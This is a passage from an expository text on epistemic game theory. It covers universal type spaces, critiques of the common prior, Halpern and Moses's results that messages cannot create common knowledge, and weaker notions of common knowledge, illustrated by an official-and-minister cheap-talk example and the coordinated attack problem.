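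The beliefs in this table also fit a common prior. Suppose Nature draws a pair of types, with probability 3/8 for an unbiased official and a trusting minister, 3/8 for a biased official and a wary minister, and 1/8 for each of the other two pairs. If each player then learns only their own type, Bayes' rule gives the beliefs in the table. But a type space does not need a common prior. If the unbiased official thought the two types of minister equally likely and the other rows stayed the same, no common prior would produce all four rows, but we could still look for an equilibrium.

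### From a few types to all of them

The table leaves out many possible ministers, such as one who thinks the two biases equally likely. If the modeller still treats the table as common knowledge, it becomes common knowledge that the minister's probability is either 1/4 or 3/4 and that an unbiased official thinks he is wary with probability exactly 1/4. Nothing in the story of the rumour supports these substantive assumptions about the players.

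Morris complains that economists accepted Harsanyi's argument that incomplete information was no obstacle, then went back to small type spaces that rule out most incomplete information. He calls this "a little 'bait and switch'". His example is the common assumption that types are independent, so that players learn nothing about the other's type from their own. Every type of minister then assigns the same probability to the official being biased, which makes that probability common knowledge, as in the earlier case where everyone knew it to be 1/2.

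The remedy is a type space with room for every possible tree. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, constructed one, and Brandenburger and Dekel (1993), in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, gave a simpler construction. Let S be the set of possible biases, here {0, 1/20}, and let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions over a set X. The things a player can be unsure about at successive levels are

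X₀ = S,

X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀),

X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁),

and so on. X₁ pairs each bias with each belief the other player might have about the bias, and X₂ adds the other player's beliefs about those pairs. A belief hierarchy is a sequence (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, …), in which δ₁ is a distribution over X₀, δ₂ a distribution over X₁, and so on.

Some of these sequences are inconsistent. A minister might give a probability of 1/4 to her being biased in δ₁, but in δ₂ give a total of 1/3 to the combinations in which she is biased. A hierarchy is coherent if each level assigns the same probabilities as the levels below it to everything they both cover. Kolmogorov's theorem on probabilities over infinite sequences then implies that each coherent hierarchy corresponds to a single distribution over S and the other player's hierarchies.

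One gap remains. He might think that her hierarchy could be incoherent, and an incoherent hierarchy does not determine what she believes about his hierarchy as a whole. Brandenburger and Dekel therefore require common knowledge of coherence: each player's beliefs are coherent, each is certain that the other's are, and so on. The hierarchies that meet this requirement form a space T in which

T ≅ Δ(S × T).

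The types in T correspond one-to-one with the distributions over the biases and the other player's types. T is called the universal type space. It includes the trusting minister and every minister missing from the four-row table.

These hierarchies contain only the beliefs that players have before anyone speaks. In signalling and cheap talk, the minister may hear a message he gave zero probability, so his hierarchy must also include what he would believe after hearing it. According to *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (De Vito, 2023), the analysis of sequential games relies on such hierarchies of conditional beliefs, which type structures can also represent.

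### Does this only move the assumption up a level?

The analysis no longer assumes that the official and the minister have common knowledge of the bias, but it now seems to assume that they have common knowledge of the type space, so critics can fairly ask whether anything has improved.

Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, use two small models to show why this matters. In terms of the flood game, suppose the official's bias is 0, and she knows this but the minister does not. One model has two states, and only she can tell them apart. The other also has states in which he has found out her bias, and she cannot tell whether he has. Both models fit the description. But if the smaller model is common knowledge, she knows that he doesn't know her bias, which the description did not say.

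Aumann's 1976 remark that a full description of a state includes who learns what was a first answer to this problem. He gave a longer answer in lecture notes from 1989, which Heifetz quotes at length in *How canonical is the canonical model?*. There Aumann worried that describing knowledge of the model might require a second model, then a third, and so on without end. His solution was to define each state as a complete and consistent list of sentences about the facts and about who knows what. A player cannot distinguish two states if he knows the same sentences in both. Aumann argued that knowing how another player's knowledge works is only a matter of understanding what "she knows" means, so the assumption that everyone knows this "has no real substance".

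In the Bayesian version, the universal type space supports his reply. Each type is defined as a complete description of a player's beliefs, and this description determines the distribution attached to the type. A minister who doubted what a given type of official believed would therefore be doubting the definition of that type. Dekel and Gul conclude that we can assume without loss of generality that the players have common knowledge of this structure, provided they also have common knowledge of coherence. They find this less controversial than assuming common knowledge of a particular set of partitions.

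The reply still relies on some assumptions. The construction begins with S, and Dekel and Gul take it to be commonly known that S contains the relevant uncertainties. If S is {0, 1/20}, then even in the universal space it is common knowledge that the official's bias is not 1/10. A modeller can enlarge S to include every bias between 0 and 1, or different rules and sets of messages, but must always start with some list of possibilities. So the charge is right about the list of possible games, but the universal space answers it for beliefs about which game on the list is being played. In standard models, anything true in every state is common knowledge. *Uncommon Knowledge*, a dissertation on epistemic game theory, examines the role of this property in Aumann's agreement theorem.

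### Why there is no universal space for knowledge

Aumann wrote his sentences in terms of what players know, which creates a problem for the construction. Heifetz accepts that players must know what "she knows" means, but shows that this does not determine which states they can tell apart.

He describes each player by an endless string of ones and zeros. The first digit is 1 if the player knows some fact, such as the official's bias. Each later digit is 1 if the player knows the digit one place earlier in the other player's string. Suppose we tell the minister whether those of her digits that are hidden from the other player eventually settle down to all ones or all zeros. This is new information, but no finite number of digits is enough to determine it, so the same finite sentences about who knows what are true whether or not she has it.

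Heifetz proved that with two players and one basic fact, as many pairs of partitions fit the states as there are sets of real numbers. He concludes that common knowledge of any one pair is an "informal but meaningful" assumption. Moscati argues instead, in *Interactive and Common Knowledge of Information Partitions*, that common knowledge of the partitions is not an additional assumption in these models.

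Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank*, proved that adding longer sentences to the construction cannot produce a universal space. Their example has a coin and two players who always end up drunk. A player who is sober at stage 0 knows how the coin landed. A player who is sober at any later numbered stage knows whether the other was sober at the previous stage.

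One more stage, which mathematicians call ω, comes after all the numbered stages. A player who is sober at ω knows whether the other's last unbroken bout of drinking before ω began at an odd or an even stage. He could not have learned this earlier, because he was drunk himself from some stage on and cannot rule out that the other's last bout began later than his own. Stage ω therefore adds a new fact. Each player can be unsure whether the other knows it, so the stages continue through ω + 1, ω + 2 and beyond.

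Heifetz and Samet call the number of stages at which something new appears the rank of the space. They show that a space never fits inside one of lower rank, and that spaces of every rank exist, even with two players and one coin. Any candidate for a universal space is therefore too small to contain some other space. Their *Hierarchies of knowledge* (1999) builds a standard space for each rank.

Probability avoids the problem because it is continuous. Suppose a clerk wonders whether it is common knowledge between the official and the minister that her bias is 0. The clerk gives a probability of 0.9 to their having one level of mutual knowledge, 0.7 to two levels, 0.6 to three, 0.55 to four, and so on down towards 0.5. Common knowledge requires all the levels, so its probability must be the limit, 0.5, which is fully determined by her probabilities for the finite levels. If the clerk instead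 knows only that she cannot rule out mutual knowledge at any particular level, that does not determine whether she can rule out common knowledge.

Mertens and Zamir's positive result relies on assumptions about which beliefs count as close to each other. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (1998), another paper by Heifetz and Samet, proves that a universal type space exists without those assumptions, although some coherent hierarchies may then not correspond to any type. Meier shows that no universal type space exists if players must assign a probability to every set of states. The original construction works when there are only two possible biases, so none of this affects the official and the minister.

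### Gul's objection to the prior

Aumann also claimed in 1987 that, for anyone who takes a Bayesian view of the world, equilibrium is "an unavoidable consequence". His argument required a common prior, meaning that players' beliefs differ only because they have seen different things. In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Gul (1998) objected that the model has two possible interpretations and that neither supports Aumann's claim.

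On one interpretation, the states are a notation for the belief hierarchies that players already have. There was never a time before the players had their private information, so it makes no sense to speak of a prior from that time or to assume that they shared it. On the other interpretation, there really was an earlier stage, at which the players had beliefs about everything, including their own future actions. Gul calls this interpretation "distinctively non-Bayesian" and sees no good reason to think that players at such a stage would have had the same beliefs.

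This criticism does not undermine the universal type space. As Dekel and Gul point out, the construction gives each type a belief but does not give the players a prior over types. Their example of a real earlier stage is an oil field where two firms each take one soil sample. Both firms know from published experiments how likely oil was beforehand and how samples vary with the amount of oil, so they have a reason to share a prior. The minister who has heard a rumour shares no such starting point with the official.

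Bonanno and Nehring (1996) answered part of the objection by giving conditions for a common prior that refer only to players' actual beliefs, not to an earlier stage. These conditions give the assumption a meaning, but do not show that players who meet as strangers will satisfy it.

Knowing finitely many levels of the players' beliefs would almost never reveal whether they have a common prior. In *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, Lipman (2003) starts with any finite model in which the players' priors differ but rule out the same states. He shows that, for any number N, another finite model has a common prior and exactly the same beliefs up to level N. If we questioned the official and the minister about their first hundred levels of belief, their answers would be compatible with a common prior unless one of them had ruled out something the other had not.

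### Cutting the tree short

Modellers can't write out an infinite tree, so they look for ways to cut it short. One way is to allow doubt up to some level and assume agreement above it, as in the table of mistaken beliefs. The official at level 4 of that table is wrong about the minister's view of her, but everything beyond that mistake follows from the equilibrium for a known bias. The minister she imagines therefore believes that the bias is common knowledge, although it isn't.

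Another way is to give the players a limited depth of reasoning. Some player must then act without thinking about the other. Suppose the official's bias is 1/20 and a naive minister takes her two boxes at face value, spending 0.25 or 0.75. The official's best response is to tick "high" above 0.45. A minister who expects this spends 0.225 or 0.725, and an official who expects that uses a cutoff of 0.425. Another round of reasoning lowers the cutoff to 0.4125. The equilibrium cutoff is 0.40, so a few steps bring the players close to it.

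The result of such a model depends on where the series starts and how far each player goes, and the payoffs don't determine either. Most of these models also apply the same limit to every topic. For example, a minister with a depth of two cannot have a third-level belief even about an order that a clerk has just read aloud to him and the official together.

A finite type space keeps all the levels and limits the number of different trees instead. Mertens and Zamir proved that a game with finitely many states can approximate any game in their framework. Small type spaces are therefore more than a convenience, but players whose beliefs are close may still behave quite differently. For knowledge rather than probability, *The hierarchical approach to modeling knowledge and common knowledge* (1999) gives conditions under which the ordinary numbered levels are enough, and those conditions can depend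 on how much detail the states contain.

Bai and Zhong (2026), in *Beyond Common Knowledge*, propose compressing the tree into a "belief forest". Each branch is a chain such as "the official believes that the minister believes that she is biased". They merge two points in a tree if they are at the same depth, concern the same player and leave that player with the same set of possible states. They say the reasoning that follows from two such points must be identical.

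Two ministers may both be unable to rule out either bias, yet differ in what they think the official believes about them. One thinks she knows that he has doubts, and the other thinks she believes he trusts her completely. If the states describe only her bias, the rule treats these two ministers as the same, although they expect different cutoffs and should spend different amounts.

Bai and Zhong also present their forest as an advance on Harsanyi, whose players, they say, have no beliefs about other players' beliefs about types. But Harsanyi's players do have such beliefs, since each row of the four-row table leads to beliefs at every level. Bai and Zhong don't show that players gain by abandoning equilibrium either. In their example, the general Cao chooses between two roads, and his enemy Liang is waiting on one of them. They calculate that Cao does at least as well as in equilibrium whatever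 he believes, but they measure his payoff by his own belief. If he is certain that the ambush is on the main road and it is on the other one, he gets the worst payoff in the game.

Repeated parts of the tree can be merged, and Harsanyi's types already do this. Two points in the tree can share a type only if the player has the same payoffs at both, and the same beliefs at every level from there on.

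## Halpern and Moses: why messages cannot create common knowledge

However many letters the official and the minister exchange about her bias, whoever writes last does not know whether that letter arrived. Halpern and Moses proved that if letters can get lost, no exchange of them can make her bias common knowledge. They also proved that even messages certain to arrive cannot create common knowledge if there is any uncertainty about when they will arrive.

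### Two generals and one messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the standard example in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. The divisions will win if they attack at the same time, but if only one attacks, it will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will attack with him. They can communicate only through a messenger, who usually takes an hour to get from one camp to the other but may lose his way in the dark or run into the enemy. The problem is to work out how long the generals will take to arrange an attack on a night when the messenger gets through every time.

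The two generals can never arrange a coordinated attack by sending messages that might not arrive. If any plan let them attack safely after some number of deliveries, there would be one that needed the fewest. Under that plan, the general who sent the last message does not know whether it arrived, so he attacks even if it did not. Because the plan ensures that they attack together, the other general must also attack without having received the last message. That message is therefore unnecessary, and a plan with one fewer delivery would work, which contradicts the assumption that this plan needed the fewest. A plan with no deliveries cannot work either, because the second general would not know about it.

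Yemini and Cohen gave a detailed proof in 1979, and remarked that such proofs were cumbersome without formal tools for reasoning about protocols, the rules that network participants follow. Halpern and Moses supplied those tools and used them to show that the generals lack common knowledge of the attack. Each delivered message adds one level of mutual knowledge, but common knowledge requires every level.

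### Runs, histories and knowledge

The table of letters in the earlier example had four states and no times. To study communication in general, Halpern and Moses needed a model in which knowledge can change from one moment to the next. It has four main parts:

- A run is a complete account of one way events could unfold from time 0, including every message and when, if ever, it arrives.
- A point is a run together with a time.
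- A participant's local history at a point is everything she has had a chance to observe by then. It consists of the information she started with, the messages she has sent and received, and the readings of her clock, if she has one.
- A protocol tells each participant what to do, given her local history.

Points now replace states, and a participant cannot distinguish two points at which she has the same history. With that change, the earlier definition of knowledge and Aumann's partition test still apply, and in this sense a computer can know a fact, just as a person can.

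Anything true in every run is common knowledge from the start, including the protocol and the dangers of the valley. The generals' difficulty therefore does not come from disagreement about how reliable the messenger is.

Halpern and Moses assumed even less about knowledge for their negative results, requiring only that what participants know depends on their histories and that they know only what is true. The results therefore also cover people who forget things or reason slowly, since such people know at most what their histories imply.

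### An attack would have to be common knowledge

A protocol for the generals is correct if neither ever attacks without the other attacking at the same time. Halpern and Moses's Proposition 4 is that, under any correct protocol, the generals have common knowledge that they are attacking whenever they attack. Let ψ be the fact that both are attacking. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that both generals attack at some point, and take any other point at which General A has the same history. His actions depend only on his history, so he attacks there too.
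2. Because the protocol is correct, General B also attacks at that other point. So ψ is true at every point that A cannot distinguish from the actual one, which means that A knows ψ.
3. The same argument applies to B. Whenever ψ is true, then, both generals know it.
4. This makes ψ self-evident in the sense defined earlier, and by the induction rule a self-evident fact is common knowledge whenever it is true.

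The argument about the generals applies to any actions that people are certain to perform at the same moment, whatever they are planning and however they communicate. In *Common knowledge revisited*, Ronald Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi prove a general version and give shaking hands as an example, since neither person can do it without the other.

### Why everyone must learn it at the same moment

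If a fact is common knowledge, everyone in the group knows that it is. Conversely, if even one member knows that the fact is common knowledge, then it is, because people can know only what is true. Halpern and Moses state this as Lemma 2. The official therefore cannot know that her zero bias is common knowledge before the minister does.

If a fact becomes common knowledge between one moment and the next, everyone in the group has learned something, so everyone's history must have changed. Lemma 3 applies the same reasoning to different runs. If even one member of the group has the same history at two points, a fact is common knowledge at both or at neither.

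This shows why letters are a poor way to create common knowledge. When the minister opens a letter, his history changes, but the official's stays the same unless she can tell from a clock that he must be opening it now.

### Lost messages

Halpern and Moses's Theorem 5 covers systems in which any message may be lost, which they describe by two conditions. First, it is always possible that no more messages will arrive. Second, a participant who receives nothing during some period must consider it possible that nobody else did either.

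A silent run is one in which no message arrives. According to the theorem, exactly the same facts are common knowledge at any given time in a run as in a silent run with the same initial information and clock readings.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages that have arrived. If none has arrived, the participants have the same histories as in the silent run, so by Lemma 3 the same facts are common knowledge.

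Now suppose that the theorem holds for every run with k deliveries or fewer, and take a run with k + 1. Suppose the minister received the last message. The official has received nothing since then, so she cannot rule out a run in which that message was lost and at most k messages arrived. Her history is the same in both runs, so Lemma 3 implies that the same facts are common knowledge in both. By assumption, the run with fewer deliveries has the same common knowledge as the silent run, so the run with k + 1 deliveries does too.

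In the earlier table of letters, this argument leads from state 1, where both letters arrived, through state 2 to state 3, the silent run. The official's zero bias is not common knowledge in state 3, so it is not common knowledge in state 1 either.

The generals have no initial plan to attack, so they do not attack if no messages arrive. The attack is therefore not common knowledge in that run and, by Theorem 5, not in any other run either. By Proposition 4, the generals never attack under any correct protocol.

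Some facts can still become common knowledge in such a system. If everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not any messages arrive.

Fagin and his co-authors point out that Theorem 5 also holds in systems where each participant has only finitely many possible states. The difficulty therefore does not come from the infinite number of levels either. In such systems, a finite level of mutual knowledge amounts to common knowledge, but the participants cannot reach it. Fagin and his co-authors explain that this level is so high that the participants could not count up to it.

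Halpern and Moses show that the generals cannot guarantee even the weaker goal that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow, although the generals can make a joint attack very likely.

### Messages that always arrive

Suppose the messenger always gets through, but there is no limit to how long he may take. A general who has heard nothing still cannot rule out that his own last message is on its way. The proof of Theorem 5 relies only on this uncertainty, not on the first condition, that messages might stop arriving altogether. The same conclusion therefore holds in this case (Theorem 7).

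A limit on the delay does not solve the problem. In Halpern and Moses's example, two processors, R2 and D2, share a link, and it is common knowledge that every message on it arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. R2 sends D2 a message with no timestamp. Suppose ε is one second and the message takes the full second.

| Seconds after sending | What D2 now knows | What R2 now knows |
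|---|---|---|
| 1 | R2 sent the message | D2 knows that R2 sent it |
| 2 | R2 knows that D2 knows | D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows |
| 3 | R2 knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows | D2 knows the fact on the left |

After one second, R2 knows that D2 has the message. But if the message took the full second, D2 has only just received it and cannot rule out that it arrived immediately. In that case R2 would have sent it only just now, and would need another second to know that D2 has it. D2 therefore does not know that R2 knows until two seconds after R2 sent the message. Because R2 must allow for the longest possible delay, it cannot know any earlier that D2 knows this.

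Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. After kε seconds there are only k levels, and common knowledge requires infinitely many, so it is never reached. Fagin and colleagues point out that the result is the same whether the message may take a day, an hour or a nanosecond.

The partition test shows why. D2 cannot rule out that R2 sent the message one second later than it did. If R2 had sent it then, R2 could not have ruled out a full second's delay, and with that delay D2 could not have ruled out that R2 sent it another second later. Ten seconds after the message left, about ten steps like these lead to a run in which R2 has not yet sent anything.

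Either of two changes to the example would make common knowledge possible. If it were common knowledge that every message took exactly one second, then one second after R2 sent this one, it would be common knowledge that R2 had sent it. The same would happen if R2 and D2 used the same clock and the message included the time of sending. If the message left at noon, then at one second past noon both would know that it had arrived, and both would know that they could both be sure of this at that moment. With the clock alone, D2 would still not know when R2 had sent the message, and the chain of later and later sending times would remain.

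### Why slight uncertainty about time is enough

In practice, no two clocks agree perfectly and no delay is known exactly. Halpern and Moses call this temporal imprecision. They prove in Theorem 8 that, in any system with this imprecision, a fact is common knowledge at time t if and only if it was common knowledge at time 0.

Suppose the official and the minister exchange electronic messages that take between one and two seconds to arrive, and neither knows exactly when the other's computer started. In another run, everything happens to the minister a hundredth of a second later than in the actual run. His computer and clock start that much later, messages to him take that much longer, and messages from him take that much less time. His messages therefore reach the official at the same times as in the actual run, and her history is the same at every moment. His history is also the same, but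 it runs a hundredth of a second late.

The official cannot tell which of the two runs she is in. In the second run, the minister cannot distinguish the present from a moment in the first run a hundredth of a second earlier. Two steps of the partition test therefore take us back a hundredth of a second in the actual run. Repeating them 6,000 times takes us back a minute, and we can continue to time 0. By Lemma 3, the same facts are common knowledge at every point along the way. The general proof allows shifts of different sizes, since the available shift depends on how close the actual delays are to their limits.

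Halpern and Moses accept that this applies to people. When the father tells the children that at least one of them is muddy, the exact moment at which each child takes in his words is uncertain, so strictly speaking his announcement never becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, add that because internet delays fluctuate, none of the new ideas raised in an online meeting is common knowledge among the participants afterwards. Even two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it, because the time their brains take to process what they see is slightly uncertain.

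People need common knowledge to coordinate perfectly, and they seem to get it every day by talking to each other, yet the theorem appears to rule this out. Economists have called this conflict the Halpern–Moses problem or paradox.

### What follows for senders and receivers

If the official's bias is not common knowledge at the start, no letter, telephone call or meeting can make it so in the strict sense, even if everyone tells the truth and is believed. Communication also cannot make the meaning of a code common knowledge. Halpern and Moses mention the designers of a computer network, who would like a new communication convention to be common knowledge. If the sexton and Paul Revere had settled the meaning of the lanterns by letter, each could have known that the other knew it, and so on for many levels, but not for all.

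The theorems allow for common knowledge that existed from the start. Halpern and Moses use a distinction from the psychologists Clark and Marshall between two ways of having common knowledge. One is to be present together when something happens, which Theorem 8 rules out. The other is to belong to a community whose members all know something, as licensed drivers know what a red light means. The equivalent in a network is information that the designers put into every processor before connecting it.

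A model of cheap talk in which b has the same value in every run is of the second kind. It can consistently assume that the bias is common knowledge at time 0 and remains so. But the modeller chooses when time 0 is. Drivers had to learn what a red light means, and if the model began before their first lesson, Theorem 8 would apply to what they learned. It would likewise apply to anything the minister has found out about the official during his career. A model can therefore still start from the assumption, but the theorem rules out the most natural explanation of how real people could come to satisfy it.

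The players do not need common knowledge of the official's report. She writes it before the minister acts, so the two never have to act at the same time, and Proposition 4 does not apply to them.

Suppose the post loses one report in ten, whatever she writes. When no report arrives, the minister learns nothing about the flood risk and spends 0.50. Her choice of words matters only when the report arrives, so she chooses the same words she would if the post were perfect. The equilibrium with three words and cutoffs at 0.133 and 0.467 therefore remains, even though she never finds out whether he read her report. She can still tell him about the risk through unreliable messages, but the two of them cannot use such messages to make the game common knowledge if it was not already.

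### A coarser clock

Theorem 8 applies only to models that describe time finely enough for the imprecision to appear. If a model measures time in minutes and every message arrives within a second, the sending and the arrival can count as simultaneous, and common knowledge becomes possible. Fagin and colleagues argue that using such a model is often reasonable. But a modeller could remove any inconvenient uncertainty this way, so Fagin and colleagues also propose a test. The modeller writes a specification of what the participants are supposed to achieve, then checks whether the participants also achieve it in the finer model.

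They apply the test to the muddy children. In the coarse model, all the children hear the father at the same moment. In the fine model, each child takes anywhere from 8 to 10 milliseconds to hear and process what he says. The specification is that a child should answer yes if they know whether they are muddy, and no otherwise. One rule is for each child who sees k muddy foreheads to answer no to the first k questions and yes to every later one. This rule meets the specification in both models, as long as no child hears another's answer before giving their own and the father waits for all the answers before asking again. The coarse model is therefore good enough, though it would not be if the children also had to answer at exactly the same instant.

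The earlier example, in which the gazette made the official's zero bias common knowledge, also used a coarse model, since its states included no times. In a finer model, the official can't tell exactly when the minister opens Monday's gazette, so her zero bias is not common knowledge. But if he always reads it before dealing with her report on Friday, he will know that her bias is zero when he decides how much to spend, and she can rely on this when she writes. The coarse model therefore gives the right answer for the flood game.

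This defence works against Theorem 8 but not Theorem 5. The generals' problem is that a message may never arrive, and measuring time in weeks does not change that.

It also has a drawback that Fagin and his co-authors openly accept: whether a fact becomes common knowledge depends on the model. Anyone who thinks of common knowledge as something in people's minds will find this odd, since two people do not learn more about each other when a theorist rounds off the time. The test can justify treating the gazette as common knowledge to predict behaviour, but it does not show that the official and the minister have any more levels of knowledge than the fine model allows. Fagin and his co-authors also answer that people can often manage with weaker kinds of coordination and correspondingly weaker kinds of common knowledge.

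### Knowledge at the moments that matter

Gonczarowski and Moses keep the fine model of time but change the definition of common knowledge. The usual definition requires everyone to have the relevant knowledge at the same moment. Gonczarowski and Moses instead require each person to have it at a particular event, such as sending or receiving a message. Suppose an official sends a minister a message that is sure to arrive but may take one or two seconds. When she sends it, she knows that he will know what it says when he receives it. When he receives it, he knows that she knew this when she sent it, and so on at every level. Neither has to know exactly when the other's event happens.

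Formally, we choose for each player an event that they can always recognise, such as sending or receiving a particular message. The new version of "everyone knows φ" is true of a run if each event happens during the run and each player knows φ whenever their event happens. Common knowledge again means that this holds at every level. In models where knowledge does not change over time, the new definition agrees with the old one.

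Gonczarowski and Moses prove that common knowledge depends on whether the events co-occur, meaning that in every possible run either all of them happen or none does. Suppose that φ is true in every run in which the official sends her message. Then φ is common knowledge in every such run, between her as she sends the message and the minister as he receives it, if and only if the message is sure to arrive, however long it takes. Their examples include a carrier pigeon that takes seven to eight hours, and a letter in the film *Back to the Future Part II* that a delivery company keeps for seventy years and delivers long after the sender has died.

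They use a new version of the generals' problem to show that the definition is useful. One general learns around noon whether conditions will be good for an attack at sundown. His messenger is sure to reach the other camp, but takes between one and two hours. Each general needs at least an hour to prepare, and neither can tell the time more precisely than sunrise, noon and sundown. Common knowledge in the old sense would come too late for them to prepare. But it is an equilibrium for the first to begin preparing when he sends the messenger and the second when the messenger arrives. Under the new definition, the generals have common knowledge of the good conditions at exactly these moments.

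Gonczarowski and Moses show that their more permissive definition keeps one of the consequences that made common knowledge interesting. They prove a version of Aumann's agreement theorem for it, and no finite number of levels of knowledge is enough for that theorem. The economist Robert Wilson wrote in 1987 that the rules of trade, once announced, are presumably common knowledge. Small uncertainties about time make this false under the old definition, which is a worry for economics in general, but it is true under the new one if the announcement is sure to reach everyone.

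A messenger who sets out may not arrive, so sending and receiving do not co-occur, and Gray's generals still cannot attack. Gonczarowski and Moses consider this the right result, because they wanted to remove the paradox about timing, not to make unreliable messages as good as reliable ones.

Suppose the post is reliable but slow, and the official sends the minister a copy of the order that fixed her department's budget. Under the new definition, her zero bias is then common knowledge between her as she posts the order and him as he reads it. This helps with the flood report only if he reads the order before he acts on the report. If the report might arrive before the order, he could still be marking her figures down when he decides how much to spend.

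She can avoid this difficulty by putting both documents in one envelope, even if the post is unreliable. If the envelope is lost, the minister has no report to misinterpret. If it arrives, he sees the proof that she is unbiased at the same time as her figures. When she writes, she therefore knows that he will know she is unbiased if he reads the report. When he reads it, he knows that she knew this, and so on at every further level. Gonczarowski and Moses describe a related concept from Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) with this conditional form, in which each participant's beliefs concern what the other will believe if and when they act. This concept can hold even when messages might be lost.

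The envelope works because only an unbiased official has an order to enclose. If she just wrote that she had no bias, the minister would have reason to doubt her, because a biased official could write the same. Halpern and Moses's theorems are about a different obstacle, which remains even when nobody has a reason to lie.

### Can people have common knowledge of anything?

Both of these replies are about time. In his 2018 article *Uncommon Knowledge* (not the dissertation of the same title mentioned earlier), Lederman argues against common knowledge without relying on clocks or messages. He presents the argument as a development of Halpern and Moses's basic idea. The game show with the toy boat, mentioned earlier in connection with Lewis's definition, comes from this article.

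The contestants, Roman and Columba, each have a button. If the boat's mast is taller than a 100 cm test mast and both press, they win $1,000 each. Anyone who presses alone, or presses when the mast is not taller, loses $100. When the boat's mast is 300 cm and in plain view, it seems completely public that they will win money by pressing.

Lederman assumes that both are ideal reasoners and that the hosts have publicly taught them two things about eyesight. First, if the mast looks a certain height to one of them, then for all that person knows, it really is that height. Second, if it looks a certain height to one, then for all that person knows, it looks 3% shorter to the other. The 3% figure roughly matches experiments on how well people compare sizes. Lederman supposes that people are right about 80% of the time when two heights differ by this much. He argues that this is not often enough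 for knowledge, just as nobody knows that a coin will land heads if it does so 80% of the time.

If public information always gave ideal reasoners common knowledge, these facts about eyesight would be common knowledge too. The chain of doubts then runs as it did with a margin of 10 cm, except that each step reduces the height by 3%. After 37 steps the height is 97.2 cm, which is less than the test mast, so the contestants do not have common knowledge that the boat's mast is taller. Lederman concludes that public information is not the same as common knowledge, even for ideal reasoners. The argument relies only on what each contestant does not know about the other's mind, so it works even if they know their own minds perfectly.

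A coarser clock does not affect this argument, because the argument does not depend on time. Gonczarowski and Moses's definition does not seem to help either. We could let Roman's event be that the mast looks tall to him, and Columba's that it looks tall to her. But wherever we draw the line for "looks tall", some masts fall just above it for one contestant and just below it for the other, so the two events do not co-occur.

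Lederman argues that the problem also affects facts that are not a matter of degree, such as whether the object is a boat, because people recognise a boat by its height, width and curvature, which are all matters of degree. A series of slight changes leads from a boat to a large piece of canvas hanging from a pole, and slight changes in volume and pitch lead from words to animal noises. If he is right, a clerk who reads an order aloud at a meeting does not even give his audience common knowledge that he spoke.

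Lederman extends the argument to every fact by imagining a series of slight changes that leads from Roman to a rock. Rocks know nothing, so if the contestants do not have common knowledge that Roman is not a rock, they do not have common knowledge that he knows anything, and therefore have no common knowledge at all. Lederman does not claim this proves that people never have common knowledge. His premises require the size of people's errors to be public, and he accepts that it rarely is, if ever. He thinks the argument undermines the reasons for believing in common knowledge and that theorists should explore the hypothesis that nobody has any.

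Thomason, a philosopher and logician, regards Lederman's arguments as more sophisticated versions of an older sceptical objection, that people who assume mutual knowledge may always be mistaken. He thinks this objection needs a philosophical remedy, not a technical one. He has a point, because much depends on how strict a standard we set for knowledge. Someone who thinks Roman can know how the mast looks to Columba without ruling out every small error will reject the 3% step. Bozdag and Roy accept that the series of levels ends at some point, but argue that the contestants may still have common knowledge in Lewis's sense.

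Even if we grant all of Lederman's premises, his argument with these figures does not rule out 37 levels of mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than the test. In the two-box version of the flood game, the effect of a mistaken belief halves every two levels, so a mistake at level 38 would move the official's cutoff by about 0.0000002. A gap at that level would make no practical difference to what she could tell the minister, but it could matter a lot in a game where the effect of a doubt does not shrink at higher levels.

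## How close to common knowledge is close enough

People can fall short of common knowledge in three ways. They may learn a fact at slightly different times, know it to only finitely many levels, or be nearly sure of it at every level without being certain. Doubts at high levels hardly matter in the flood game, but in the generals' problem a doubt at the hundredth level can stop both generals from attacking.

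### Learning at different times

Suppose the gazette that announces the official's fixed budget reaches each office between Monday morning and Wednesday morning. When the minister reads his copy on Tuesday, he knows that the official has read hers or will read it by Wednesday, and that she will know the same about him. Halpern and Moses defined three weaker versions of common knowledge for situations like this. Each keeps the self-referring definition, C(φ) = E(φ and C(φ)), but changes the meaning of E, "everyone knows".

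| Version | "Everyone knows φ" becomes | What people can coordinate | Messages that create it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | Each person knows φ at some time within the same period of length ε | Acting within ε of each other | Sure to arrive, at times no more than ε apart |
| Eventual common knowledge | Each person knows φ at some time | All acting sooner or later | Sure to arrive, after any delay |
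| Timestamped common knowledge | Each person knows φ when their own clock shows T | Acting at T by their own clocks | Sure to arrive by T on every clock, with T written in the message |

The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on the participants' clocks. If the clocks always agree, it is full common knowledge at time T. If they can differ by up to ε, it implies ε-common knowledge. For the gazette, ε is two days. If each clock is guaranteed only to show T at some point, it implies eventual common knowledge. T can also be a stage in a procedure, such as the end of the second round, which participants may reach at different moments.

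None of this helps Gray's generals, whose messenger may never arrive. Suppose General A favours an attack, and the messenger happens to go back and forth for ever without getting lost. Then everyone will eventually know that A favours it, everyone will eventually know that everyone will eventually know, and so on at every level. Halpern and Moses show that A's view still never becomes eventual common knowledge. For these weaker versions, the self-referring definition demands more than the infinite list of levels, and coordinated action requires the self-referring kind.

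The weaker versions work well for computers, which follow whatever protocol their designers give them. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show that these versions can fail for people who act in their own interests. Suppose General A learns that the enemy is weak and sends General B one message, which is equally likely to arrive immediately or after one second. The generals have no shared clock. Each general gains 1 for every second in which both are attacking, loses 2 for every second in which he attacks alone, and gets 0 while he waits.

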